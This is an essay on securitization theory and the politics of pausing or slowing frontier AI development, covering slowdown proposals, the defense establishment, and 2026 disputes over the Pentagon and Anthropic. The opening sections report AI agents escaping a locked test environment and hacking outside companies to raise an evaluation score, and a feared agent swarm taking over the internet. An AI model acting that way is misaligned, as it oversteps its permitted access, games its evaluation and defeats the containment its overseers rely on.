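# Securitization of AI and the prospects for a late pause

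## Early pauses, late pauses and the defense establishment

A pause in AI development is an enforced halt or slowdown in building more capable AI systems. Hospitals, banks and armies would keep the models they already have. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. By the autumn of 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were asking for slower development, and their companies were also working closely with the US government on national security, which made a pause partly a military question.

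### What counts as a pause

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the breach forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI made that decision itself and could reverse it. An enforced pause needs someone outside the developer who can detect violations and penalize them.

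The simplest form is a halt, in which developers stop training models above a stated level of capability or computing power. Inspectors only have to check whether a large training run is taking place.

A slowdown is harder to define than a pause. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, calls for one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Under his proposal, model training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Progress, he writes, "will still seem fast". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds the word "pacing" vague and proposes a conditional version. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and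 computing power into safety research or into spreading existing models more widely. Capabilities might still improve much faster under this rule than they do today. Such a slowdown is slow only compared with what developers would otherwise have done, which inspectors cannot observe.

In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Wheatley (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the leading developers should leave more time between major advances so that evaluators can test each model properly before its release. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including what Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

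Any of these can bind one company, one country or several, and Amodei's plan covers all three in turn. Anthropic has committed to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists with employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where legal barriers exist. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as the difficulty of verifying compliance allows.

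Amodei writes that American companies, acting alone, can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). By this reasoning, if the lead were nine months, the companies could slow down by nine months in total, and a month used early would not be available later, when they might need it more. IFP, however, pairs its preparations for pacing with tighter export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which would lengthen the American lead and so allow a longer slowdown.

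### Early and late pauses

An early pause is one that governments adopt while the danger and the military payoff of more capable AI are both uncertain, and a late pause is one they adopt when decisive strategic advantage seems near. A state has decisive strategic advantage when its lead is large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position, despite their power to retaliate.

| | Early pause | Late pause |
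|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Forecasts, arguments and small experiments | Real incidents, and tests on systems close to the dangerous ones |
| Military payoff | Distant and disputed | Large and apparently near |
| Incentive to cheat | Modest: a secret project gains a lead of uncertain use | Strong: a short secret project might settle the contest |
| Number of actors | Unclear, since nobody knows which companies and states will matter | Few at the very front, with their governments directly involved, and an unknown number close behind |

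A later pause would give researchers better evidence to work with. Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense", because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei compares trying to make them safe to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and Amodei argues that an extra year or two before critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk. Supporters of the 2023 proposal can reply that diplomats and engineers can also use extra time to work out treaties and inspection methods, and that much of this work does not depend on how capable the models are.

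States have less military reason to cheat on an early pause than on a late one. A state that secretly trains a model during an early pause gets a somewhat better model whose military use is unclear, and its rivals have time to recover once they find out. During a late pause, a few months of secret training might produce an advantage that rivals can never undo. Governments know this about each other, so they also become more suspicious, and one that has no wish to cheat may still break a late pause because it fears that another already has.

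The number of actors is the hardest of the four to predict. The cost of training the strongest models may keep all but a few countries from competing. But followers can copy those models, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. IFP wants several US agencies to help companies counter distillation. A late pause could rest on an agreement between two governments if copying takes years, but if it takes months, the pause has to bind the followers as well, and each additional party makes verification harder.

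### The defense establishment

A country's defense establishment consists of its defense ministry, armed services and intelligence agencies, together with the laboratories tied to them, the companies that sell to them and the legislators who oversee them. In the United States, this includes Congress, the Department of War (until 2025 the Department of Defense), the National Security Agency and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research. People in the defense establishment disagree about pauses. An intelligence analyst who doubts that a rival would keep its word and a contractor with a product to sell may oppose the same pause for different reasons, while an officer who worries that the software is unreliable may welcome it.

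AI companies are now partly inside the defense establishment. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Leicht and Singer (2026) note that American AI companies have become central collaborators in national security, despite a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon earlier in the year. The government is building several companies' models into its work, including Anthropic's. Some of the firms that want to slow frontier AI development therefore also supply agencies that may want it to continue.

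In the United States, the president and Congress would normally decide on a pause, not the defense establishment. Leicht lists what the government would have to do: agree that pacing is desirable, remove the regulatory barriers to coordination between companies, write the industry's consensus into law so that no developer can defect, and eventually extend the arrangement abroad. Defense officials can influence each step.

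The defense establishment can block a pause by advising a president that a rival would cheat and that inspectors would find out too late. It can also lobby senators to reject a treaty, which needs the votes of two thirds of those present, so 34 opponents in a full Senate are enough to stop one. Less visibly, it can shape the terms of a pause. If a pause covers commercial training runs but exempts classified ones, companies stop and the armed forces continue, perhaps with the same engineers.

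Enforcing a pause may depend entirely on the defense establishment. IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without a foreign government's cooperation. It also wants DARPA to set up research programs on verification, and the Department of War to help write guidelines for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft. A government needs to see a rival's data centers to know whether the rival has paused, and the people with the tools to do that mostly work in intelligence. The same agencies could end up providing both the evidence that a pause is holding and the arguments for abandoning it.

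### The slowdown calls of 2026

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signatories, 1,171 at one early count and nearly 1,400 by mid-September, include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to slow development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They also wrote that every company and country faces intense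 competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Amodei's essay of September 12 went further by calling for slower progress now, for two reasons. First, Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second reason is the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, just as disobedient but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

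Berkowitz reports that the heads of rival laboratories endorsed the essay within nine hours: first Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, then Altman, then Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind. Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators at OpenAI. But the four men had not agreed on what "slow" would mean in practice. David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied that slowing down lets adversaries catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. President Trump indicated that he was not interested, according to Leicht and Singer, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Singer expects that Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies begin to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

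These calls fall somewhere between an early pause and a late one. The evidence of danger is much stronger than in 2023 because it now includes a real incident. But Amodei's two reasons concern the speed of research and the loss of control over AI systems, and neither depends on any state being close to a decisive military edge.

How long that middle position lasts depends on how fast AI is improving, and the closest outside look at that speed came in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities of AI models, studied internal Anthropic data for about eleven weeks and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice that of a year earlier. METR's researchers tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the acceleration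 to help from AI, according to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and they saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year.

The estimate is imprecise. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyze the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when they include models from other laboratories. Progress that used to take a year would take six months at the central figure, about eleven at the low end and about four at the high end. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. IFP notes that independent benchmarking by Epoch AI, a research group, showed no recent speed-up as of August.

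The type of task also matters, because much of METR's evidence comes from problems with clear answers. Some military tasks have them, such as breaking into a network, which either succeeds or fails, but judging an adversary's intentions does not. Faster progress also does not necessarily mean present danger. In a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

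If the central estimate is roughly right, governments have perhaps half as long as they would have expected a year ago before the conditions of a late pause arrive. Whether they could still agree to one depends partly on whether it becomes harder to hold back once officials and voters accept AI as a threat to national survival that justifies exceptional measures, a process scholars call securitization. It also depends on whether defense establishments would accept a late pause when they would be giving up the most, and on what terms.

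## What securitization means

The theory of securitization comes from a group of scholars known as the Copenhagen School. The theory's standard statement is the 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Scholars were then extending the study of security from armies and borders to matters such as the environment and the economy, and the Copenhagen School had doubts about this. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), its members argued that the concept of security tends to put the state at the center of a problem and can lead to excessive responses outside the normal limits of law and politics.

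Securitization scholars study how an issue comes to be treated as a security matter. Road crashes kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, and the government deals with them through speed limits and vehicle standards. Terrorism has killed far fewer, but after 2001 the government responded with wars, mass surveillance and detention without trial. When scholars call an issue securitized, they mean that someone has persuaded others to treat it as a threat to survival, whether or not the threat is real. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still agree on whether a government has securitized it.

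### The five elements

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) breaks securitization into five elements. An example of how they apply to AI is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report to Congress, which recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

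- The securitizing actor is whoever presents the issue as a threat. Here it is the commission, which has some authority in Washington because Congress set it up to give advice.
- The referent object is whatever the actor says needs protection, in this case the United States.
- The existential threat is a danger to the referent object's survival. For the commission, it is that China reaches AGI first.
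- The audience consists of the people who can accept or reject the case for exceptional measures. Congress is the main one, since it would have to pay for the program.
- Exceptional measures are actions outside normal politics. The original Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion in secret, and most members of Congress did not know what the money was for.

The proposal alone is only a securitizing move. *WMD, WMD, WMD*, an article on how repeating vague phrases can help securitize an issue, quotes the 1998 book's two stages. An actor first argues that an existential threat is urgent and deserves priority, and the issue is securitized only when a significant audience accepts the argument.

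The article also points to a tension in the theory. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde wanted to treat securitization as an act performed by speaking, the way a judge passes sentence by pronouncing it. But convincing an audience is a different kind of act, because a speaker can use all the right words and still fail. The persuasion version is more useful for AI because researchers can look for evidence in votes, budgets, emergency powers and rules that officials have set aside.

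In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) discusses how American officials have presented Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. The outcome is still open, and depends on whether European companies, publics and policymakers accept the warning or go by their own good experience with Chinese technology. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown also had several features of a securitizing move, including a grave danger close at hand and a demand that governments act. Neither Trump nor Beijing took it up, so at that point the two audiences that mattered most had not accepted it.

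### Militarization and ordinary regulation

Militarization means that armed forces adopt a technology and adapt it to their purposes, which can happen without any emergency. An air force that buys software to schedule aircraft maintenance is militarizing AI through routine procurement. Governments can also securitize an issue with little military involvement, as many did in 2020 when they closed schools and borders because of COVID-19. With AI, securitization and militarization will probably go together. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect states that securitize AI on national grounds to militarize it as well, because a lead in military AI could transform their international position.

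In ordinary regulation, legislators weigh safety against cost, companies lobby, and the result is usually a compromise that a later legislature can change. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider this normal politics and compare it to what drug makers and the aviation industry already do. They think securitization would probably be needed before a stricter regime, in which a government or an international agency registers, monitors and controls every AI system above some level of capability.

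An enforced halt to AI training is much closer to the strict regime than to a reporting rule, so supporters of a pause may need governments to treat AI as an emergency. But the emergency officials find easiest to believe in may be a Chinese lead in AI, which is a reason to speed up development.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers who equate leadership in AI with national security turn a choice among several legitimate policies into a yes-or-no question of national survival, and so create a nearly irresistible case against meaningful rules. It draws part of its evidence from companies' submissions to the federal government on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that policies favoring technological dynamism and open markets best serve the country's national security interests. The submissions show that companies use the language of security when they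 ask for lighter regulation, but not whether it persuaded officials, who are its audience.

### Threat logic and risk logic

Officials can also treat AI as a security matter without naming an enemy or declaring an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish between threat-based securitization, risk-based securitization and normal politics, following earlier research on climate policy.

| | Threat logic | Risk logic | Normal politics |
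|---|---|---|---|
| How people describe the issue | Direct harm to something they value, often from an identifiable enemy | Conditions that could lead to harm | A manageable problem |
| Aim | Defend against the danger | Improve oversight and resilience | Get the most benefit through trade-offs |
| What it justifies | Secrecy and action without the usual constraints | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise with other goals |
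| AI example | A crash program to beat China | Outside testing before a model's release | A budget for AI in schools |

Under risk logic, officials accept that they cannot eliminate the danger and have to manage it indefinitely. The political scientist Olaf Corry, who developed the idea in work on climate change, calls this a second-order security policy. Long-term planning replaces emergency action, and security becomes one concern alongside economic and social ones.

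Both logics have drawbacks. Officials who invoke a threat can bypass normal decision-making, divert money from other priorities and keep the public in a constant sense of crisis. Risk logic is calmer, but it can make people feel insecure all the time and encourage them to monitor themselves. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still prefer risk logic for AI, because it lets governments take the dangers seriously without a permanent emergency and fits better with international agreements. In the long run, they would like AI to be handled entirely through normal politics.

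Amodei's proposed slowdown, with outside evaluators and more time between major advances, mostly follows risk logic. A late pause would be harder to justify that way, because a government might not give up a large military gain for wider safety margins. Threat logic could also support a pause, but only if officials saw AI itself, or a war over it, as the threat.

### A study of 25 American texts

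To see which logic prevails in the United States, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed 25 texts published up to 2024 by US government bodies, technical and scientific organizations and experts, and the press (represented by CNN and The New York Times). For the government texts, they searched the websites of executive departments for documents that explicitly discuss AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They tried not to pick only texts that suited a hypothesis, and included some with nuanced or contradictory views of the risks.

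They then labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They drew up the first list from securitization theory and added codes after a first round of reading. "Security" was the most frequent code, used 1,367 times, followed by "risk" with 1,135, while "threat" had 383 and "adversary" 255. They also counted how often two codes occurred together. "Regulation" coincided with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once. "Risk" is about three times as common as "threat", which explains only part of the difference between 66 and 7. "Adversary" coincided with "militarization" 18 times.

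The clearest contrast is between Biden's 2023 executive order and the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress. In the order, "regulation" makes up 20.32 percent of all codings and "militarization" 1.60 percent. In the commission's report, "militarization" makes up 10.67 percent and "regulation" 3.34 percent, and the researchers count 696 references to China. They conclude that defense and security bodies tend to use threat logic, while the White House and civilian departments tend to use risk logic. Two of the 25 texts followed neither logic, including a 2024 State Department statement on AI and sustainable development.

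Their second explanation is that most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this inconclusive because there are few documents to compare and one of Trump's executive orders, from 2020, mentions defense but mostly treats the dangers as indirect.

This small, hand-picked corpus shows that both ways of talking exist within one government, and roughly what each sounds like, but not how common either is or whether the balance has shifted. All the texts predate Trump's second term. The two documents in the main comparison differ in several ways at once. One gives instructions to agencies, so it naturally contains a lot of regulation, and the other comes from a commission whose job was national security. They are also four years apart, under different presidents. The researchers don't report checking whether a second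 person would have assigned the same codes.

The "militarization" code probably measures subject matter more than alarm. Its highest reported share, 43.7 percent, is in a report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which writes neutral briefings for legislators. A report on that subject had to describe military uses at length. The researchers studied only speakers, so their results cover securitizing moves but not whether Congress or the public accepted them.

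A comparison across countries suggests another reason for caution about texts. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) begins with the observation that American, European and Chinese rhetoric on AI is converging while governance remains fragmented. According to the study, securitization theory explains well why AI has entered the security agenda but not what institutions then do. In China, for instance, officials treat threats as challenges to social stability and national development and respond with comprehensive, state-centered regulation. A Chinese and an American official could agree that AI is a grave danger and mean different things by it.

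### Securitization on behalf of humanity

Most securitization concerns states or similar groups. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, recall the Copenhagen School's two reasons for this: such groups can easily present each other as threats, and it is hard to find an audience for claims about the security of an individual or of the whole world. They use the term macrosecuritization for cases where the referent object is larger than a state. The Cold War is the standard example, since each side claimed to be defending a whole way of life, and people understood many local conflicts in terms of that claim.

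Humanity is the largest possible referent object but one of the weakest. A nation becomes more conscious of itself when it has a rival, and humanity has none. Most of the technical and scientific texts in the 2025 discourse study still present AI as a danger to humanity as a whole. Among them are the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists. These statements warn of catastrophic risk and call for international governance. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023 follows threat logic more closely, because it names extinction as the danger and lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

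Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why such appeals tend to fail. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints the abstract of his dissertation, which he completed shortly before his death. Sears starts from the premise that no world authority can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers. In each case, the view that humanity is under threat and states need to restrain themselves together competes with the view that the nation is under threat from its rivals. When the national view wins, governments put their own power and security ahead of human survival and fear their rivals more than the common danger.

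Sears names three conditions that decide which account prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much domestic actors with security interests influence the state, and what political leaders believe about the threats. A country's defense establishment can affect the last two.

Sears examined three cases in detail: the attempts to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, which ended without an agreement; the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, which produced a treaty; and AI since 2014. He looked more briefly at others, including the ozone hole, nuclear winter and climate change. The record is mixed, and the international response to the ozone hole is usually counted among the successes.

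Scholars disagree about how often macrosecuritization has succeeded. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, write that none of the many attempts to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons and climate change has succeeded, and that existing studies struggle to explain why, partly because scholars have neglected failed cases. If they are right, great-power rivalry is one of several plausible explanations for the failures.

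*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work and adds another explanation, based on timing. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* summarizes the argument. When scientists first built the atomic bomb, people disagreed about whether it threatened all of humanity. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built institutions around the weapon, which made it hard to eliminate. This pattern, known as the Collingridge dilemma, could also apply to AI. In that case, a late pause would have stronger evidence of danger behind it than an early one, but it would be harder to achieve because armed forces would have come to depend on the technology.

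The article also argues that leaders keep postponing action on a danger that is unlikely in any single year, even if it is likely over a century. Nuclear deterrence may well hold until the next election, so no particular government feels compelled to replace it. A government near a decisive advantage in AI might reason the same way about one more training run.

Some scholars doubt that securitizing AI on humanity's behalf would be an improvement. Responding to Sears in *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) observe that he takes a largely positive view of security, as both attainable and desirable. Wæver himself warned that states can use securitization to expand their power without good reason. Appeals to humanity carry the same danger. Governments might need far more intrusive surveillance than they have now to make sure that nobody anywhere was training a forbidden model.

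### The argument over "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had founded an AI investment firm, published a long essay, "Situational Awareness". He argued that the United States had to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before China, and predicted that the government would eventually run the effort. Gideon Futerman, who writes about existential risk, responded a month later with a critique based on Sears's work.

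Futerman argues that Aschenbrenner's essay helps bring about the dangerous race that Aschenbrenner claims only to describe. By Futerman's count, it uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. It uses "existential" seven times, three of them about a race with China and only one clearly about AI's danger to humanity. These counts are crude, and Aschenbrenner does discuss the danger of losing control of AI, but they fit with how Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the essay, as national, threat-based securitization. Because the essay names the "free world", which is larger than a state, as the thing to protect, it could strictly count as macrosecuritization. Futerman replies that defending the free world would in practice look much like defending the United States, as it often did during the Cold War.

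If officials accept this account, Futerman expects governments to regard supremacy in AI as a condition of survival and to find it hard to consider a moratorium or a joint international project. They would make decisions in secret, and people who urge caution would lose influence, as some of the atomic scientists did. Futerman also doubts Aschenbrenner's hope that a government would use a lead to slow down. Work on the atomic bomb continued after Germany's program had failed, and during the Cold War American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. Defense officials may believe they are in a close race when they are well ahead. That matters for Amodei's plan to slow down by as much as the American lead allows, because someone has to judge how large the lead is.

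### Replies to Futerman

One reader of the critique objected to Futerman's claim that national securitization is dangerous "definitionally" if it leads to macrosecuritization failure. The reader argued that a definition cannot prove facts about the world. In Sears's usage, "failure" already means that states did not do enough to neutralize the danger, so the definition cannot show that a national framing causes them to do too little. Futerman admitted that the wording was poor and could imagine cases in which macrosecuritization fails but states still act effectively.

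The remaining claim is historical and rests on few cases. One of Sears's three detailed cases, AI, is unfinished, and another produced a treaty. The failure to control atomic energy is the strongest case, but relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were already getting worse in 1946. Their rivalry could have produced both the national framing and the failure to agree, in which case talking about the bomb differently would have changed little.

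A commenter replying to Futerman raised a similar doubt, that military and economic incentives might do as much as speeches to securitize AI, or more. If so, advocates can change what officials say about AI without changing what they want from it. Futerman accepts that material conditions make some issues easier to securitize than others, but holds that how people come to describe an issue is decisive. The history of the atomic bomb does not settle this, because in the 1940s the incentives and the rhetoric both favored securitizing it.

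The reader who had questioned the word "definitionally" was also moving toward Aschenbrenner's view, because political opposition to sensible measures seemed overwhelming and national security officials might have enough influence with Republicans to get something done. A pause would need those officials for enforcement in any case. Futerman replied that their record on dangers of this kind is very poor, and that advocates could appeal to other things Republicans care about. This reply is a stronger argument against letting security officials define the problem than against asking for their help once others have defined it.

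National measures can also protect other countries, whatever their motive. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that fears terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons. It might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of DNA orders, which would make people everywhere a little safer. A rule that forces American companies to protect their model weights from Chinese spies would also make it harder for criminals to get them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that it is easier for a state to start with domestic measures than with a multilateral agreement. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, makes the related point about nuclear weapons that a policy that risks the collapse of civilization fails as national security, because national security is supposed to ensure survival.

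Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use biological weapons as their precedent. They write that states first gave up their programs for national security reasons and only then negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States wanted to keep the weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and ending its own program lowered the risk for everyone. The precedent has a serious weakness, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its program.

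National measures can make things worse for everyone when the feared danger is a rival's progress. A state may then spend more on its own AI and develop it less carefully, or even consider attacking the rival's data centers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect the result to depend on how officials weigh the dangers of AI against their hostility to rivals, and on how much advantage they think the technology would give whoever controls it. By definition, that expected advantage is very large when governments have to decide on a late pause.

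## How far governments treat AI as a security emergency

In the first half of 2026, the US government blacklisted an American AI company under laws against sabotage, then used export controls to cut foreigners off from the same company's newest models. Both actions look like the exceptional measures that securitization scholars describe. Securitization also depends on which threats officials named and who accepted them as real. By those tests, the US government has securitized some parts of AI policy and left others to ordinary politics. Other governments matter too, but American court cases have made far more internal material public.

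### The Pentagon's wartime memo

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) on January 9. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and told commanders to approach risk "as if we were at war". He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend, and doubts about it are among the main reasons people give for a pause.

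Hegseth also wanted the armed forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive requirements not set by statute. In a speech at SpaceX the same month, he promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", as Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

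Most of these measures are less exceptional than the memo's language. A cabinet secretary can normally change a department's internal rules and contract terms, and the board has no power over laws that Congress has passed. Hegseth's readers were his subordinates, who have to obey whether or not he convinces them, so the memo on its own is closer to militarization than to securitization. Its sentence about alignment concerns how fast the armed forces adopt existing models, not how fast laboratories build new ones. Still, officials who have accepted that ranking of risks for today's models would need a strong reason to reverse it for more capable ones.

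Hegseth sees falling behind as the threat. He wrote of "adversaries" without naming China, and in April he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "we absolutely have to stay ahead", according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026). The article also cites a New York Times report that Chinese autonomous drones in a military parade had alarmed Pentagon officials, who concluded that the United States was lagging. Around the same time, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

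Some of the people whose support Hegseth needed have gone along with him. Congress had already provided extra money in its 2025 budget law. On May 1 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their technology on classified networks. According to the announcement, the companies share the department's conviction that American leadership in AI is indispensable to national security. This is weak evidence that the companies were persuaded, because they had commercial reasons to sign.

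### The blacklisting of Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" had by then led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude models defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to drop every restriction on military use of Claude. The company dropped most of them but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and it argued that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance that AI makes possible.

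On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without restrictions. Rita Lin, the judge in the case, pointed out that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, writing that the company's selfishness had put national security "in JEOPARDY". Hegseth then forbade military contractors to do business with Anthropic, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. Congress had defined that term as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The 2012 instructions of Hegseth's department gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists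 as examples of adversaries.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. On August 27 Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, and its lawyers had since backed away from the memo's main argument, that Anthropic could access its models after delivering them. The morning after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo, emailed Amodei about a new contract and told him "we are very close here".

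In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported.

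Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. They called the Pentagon's security rationale a pretext and warned that the ruling would threaten every defense contractor (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The group describes itself as bipartisan, though its best-known members, such as Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, served Democratic presidents. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of late November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

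The judges in this dispute were part of the audience for the security claim, since they could undo the measure. Lin looked for evidence behind the claim and found almost none. The majority in Washington asked mainly whether the decision was the secretary's to make. The majority's approach helps officials a great deal, because they have to invoke national security without having to prove the danger.

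The danger Hegseth described was a supplier that set conditions, not AI itself. Anthropic limited its models for safety reasons and ended up on a list meant for saboteurs, and other companies that might want to slow down will have noticed. But Anthropic's conditions concerned how its models were used, not the pace of development. The Pentagon also kept negotiating, which suggests it wanted leverage at least as much as protection.

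### The order that took two models offline

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone.

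The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before any foreign person could access either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the requirement. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that could help the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

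Lutnick stretched the rule about particular countries to cover all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons. He also treated a model's reply to a prompt as an export, although the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not one. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote use. A company with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing in part that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

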